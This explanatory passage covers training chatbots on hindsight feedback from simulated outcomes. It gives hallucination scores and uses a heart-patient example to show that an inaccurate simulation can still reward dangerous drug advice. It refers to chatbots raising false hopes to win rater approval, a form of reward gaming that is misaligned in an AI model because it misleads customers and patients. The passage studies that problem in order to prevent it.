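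Training on hindsight feedback also helped outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model scored an average of 0.44, the one trained on hindsight feedback 0.50, and the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. However, a simulation that gets the outcome wrong can still reward bad advice.

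The outcome of the shopping task was easy to simulate because a table listed whether each television had 8K resolution. To simulate what happens to the heart patient, a model would have to know that the syndrome makes diltiazem dangerous. If it has only learned how the drug works in ordinary atrial fibrillation, the simulated patient will recover and the rater will approve the answer. Feedback from real patients would not have this flaw, but it would arrive only after someone had received the drug. A cardiologist would therefore have to check the simulated outcomes before a developer used them to train a model.
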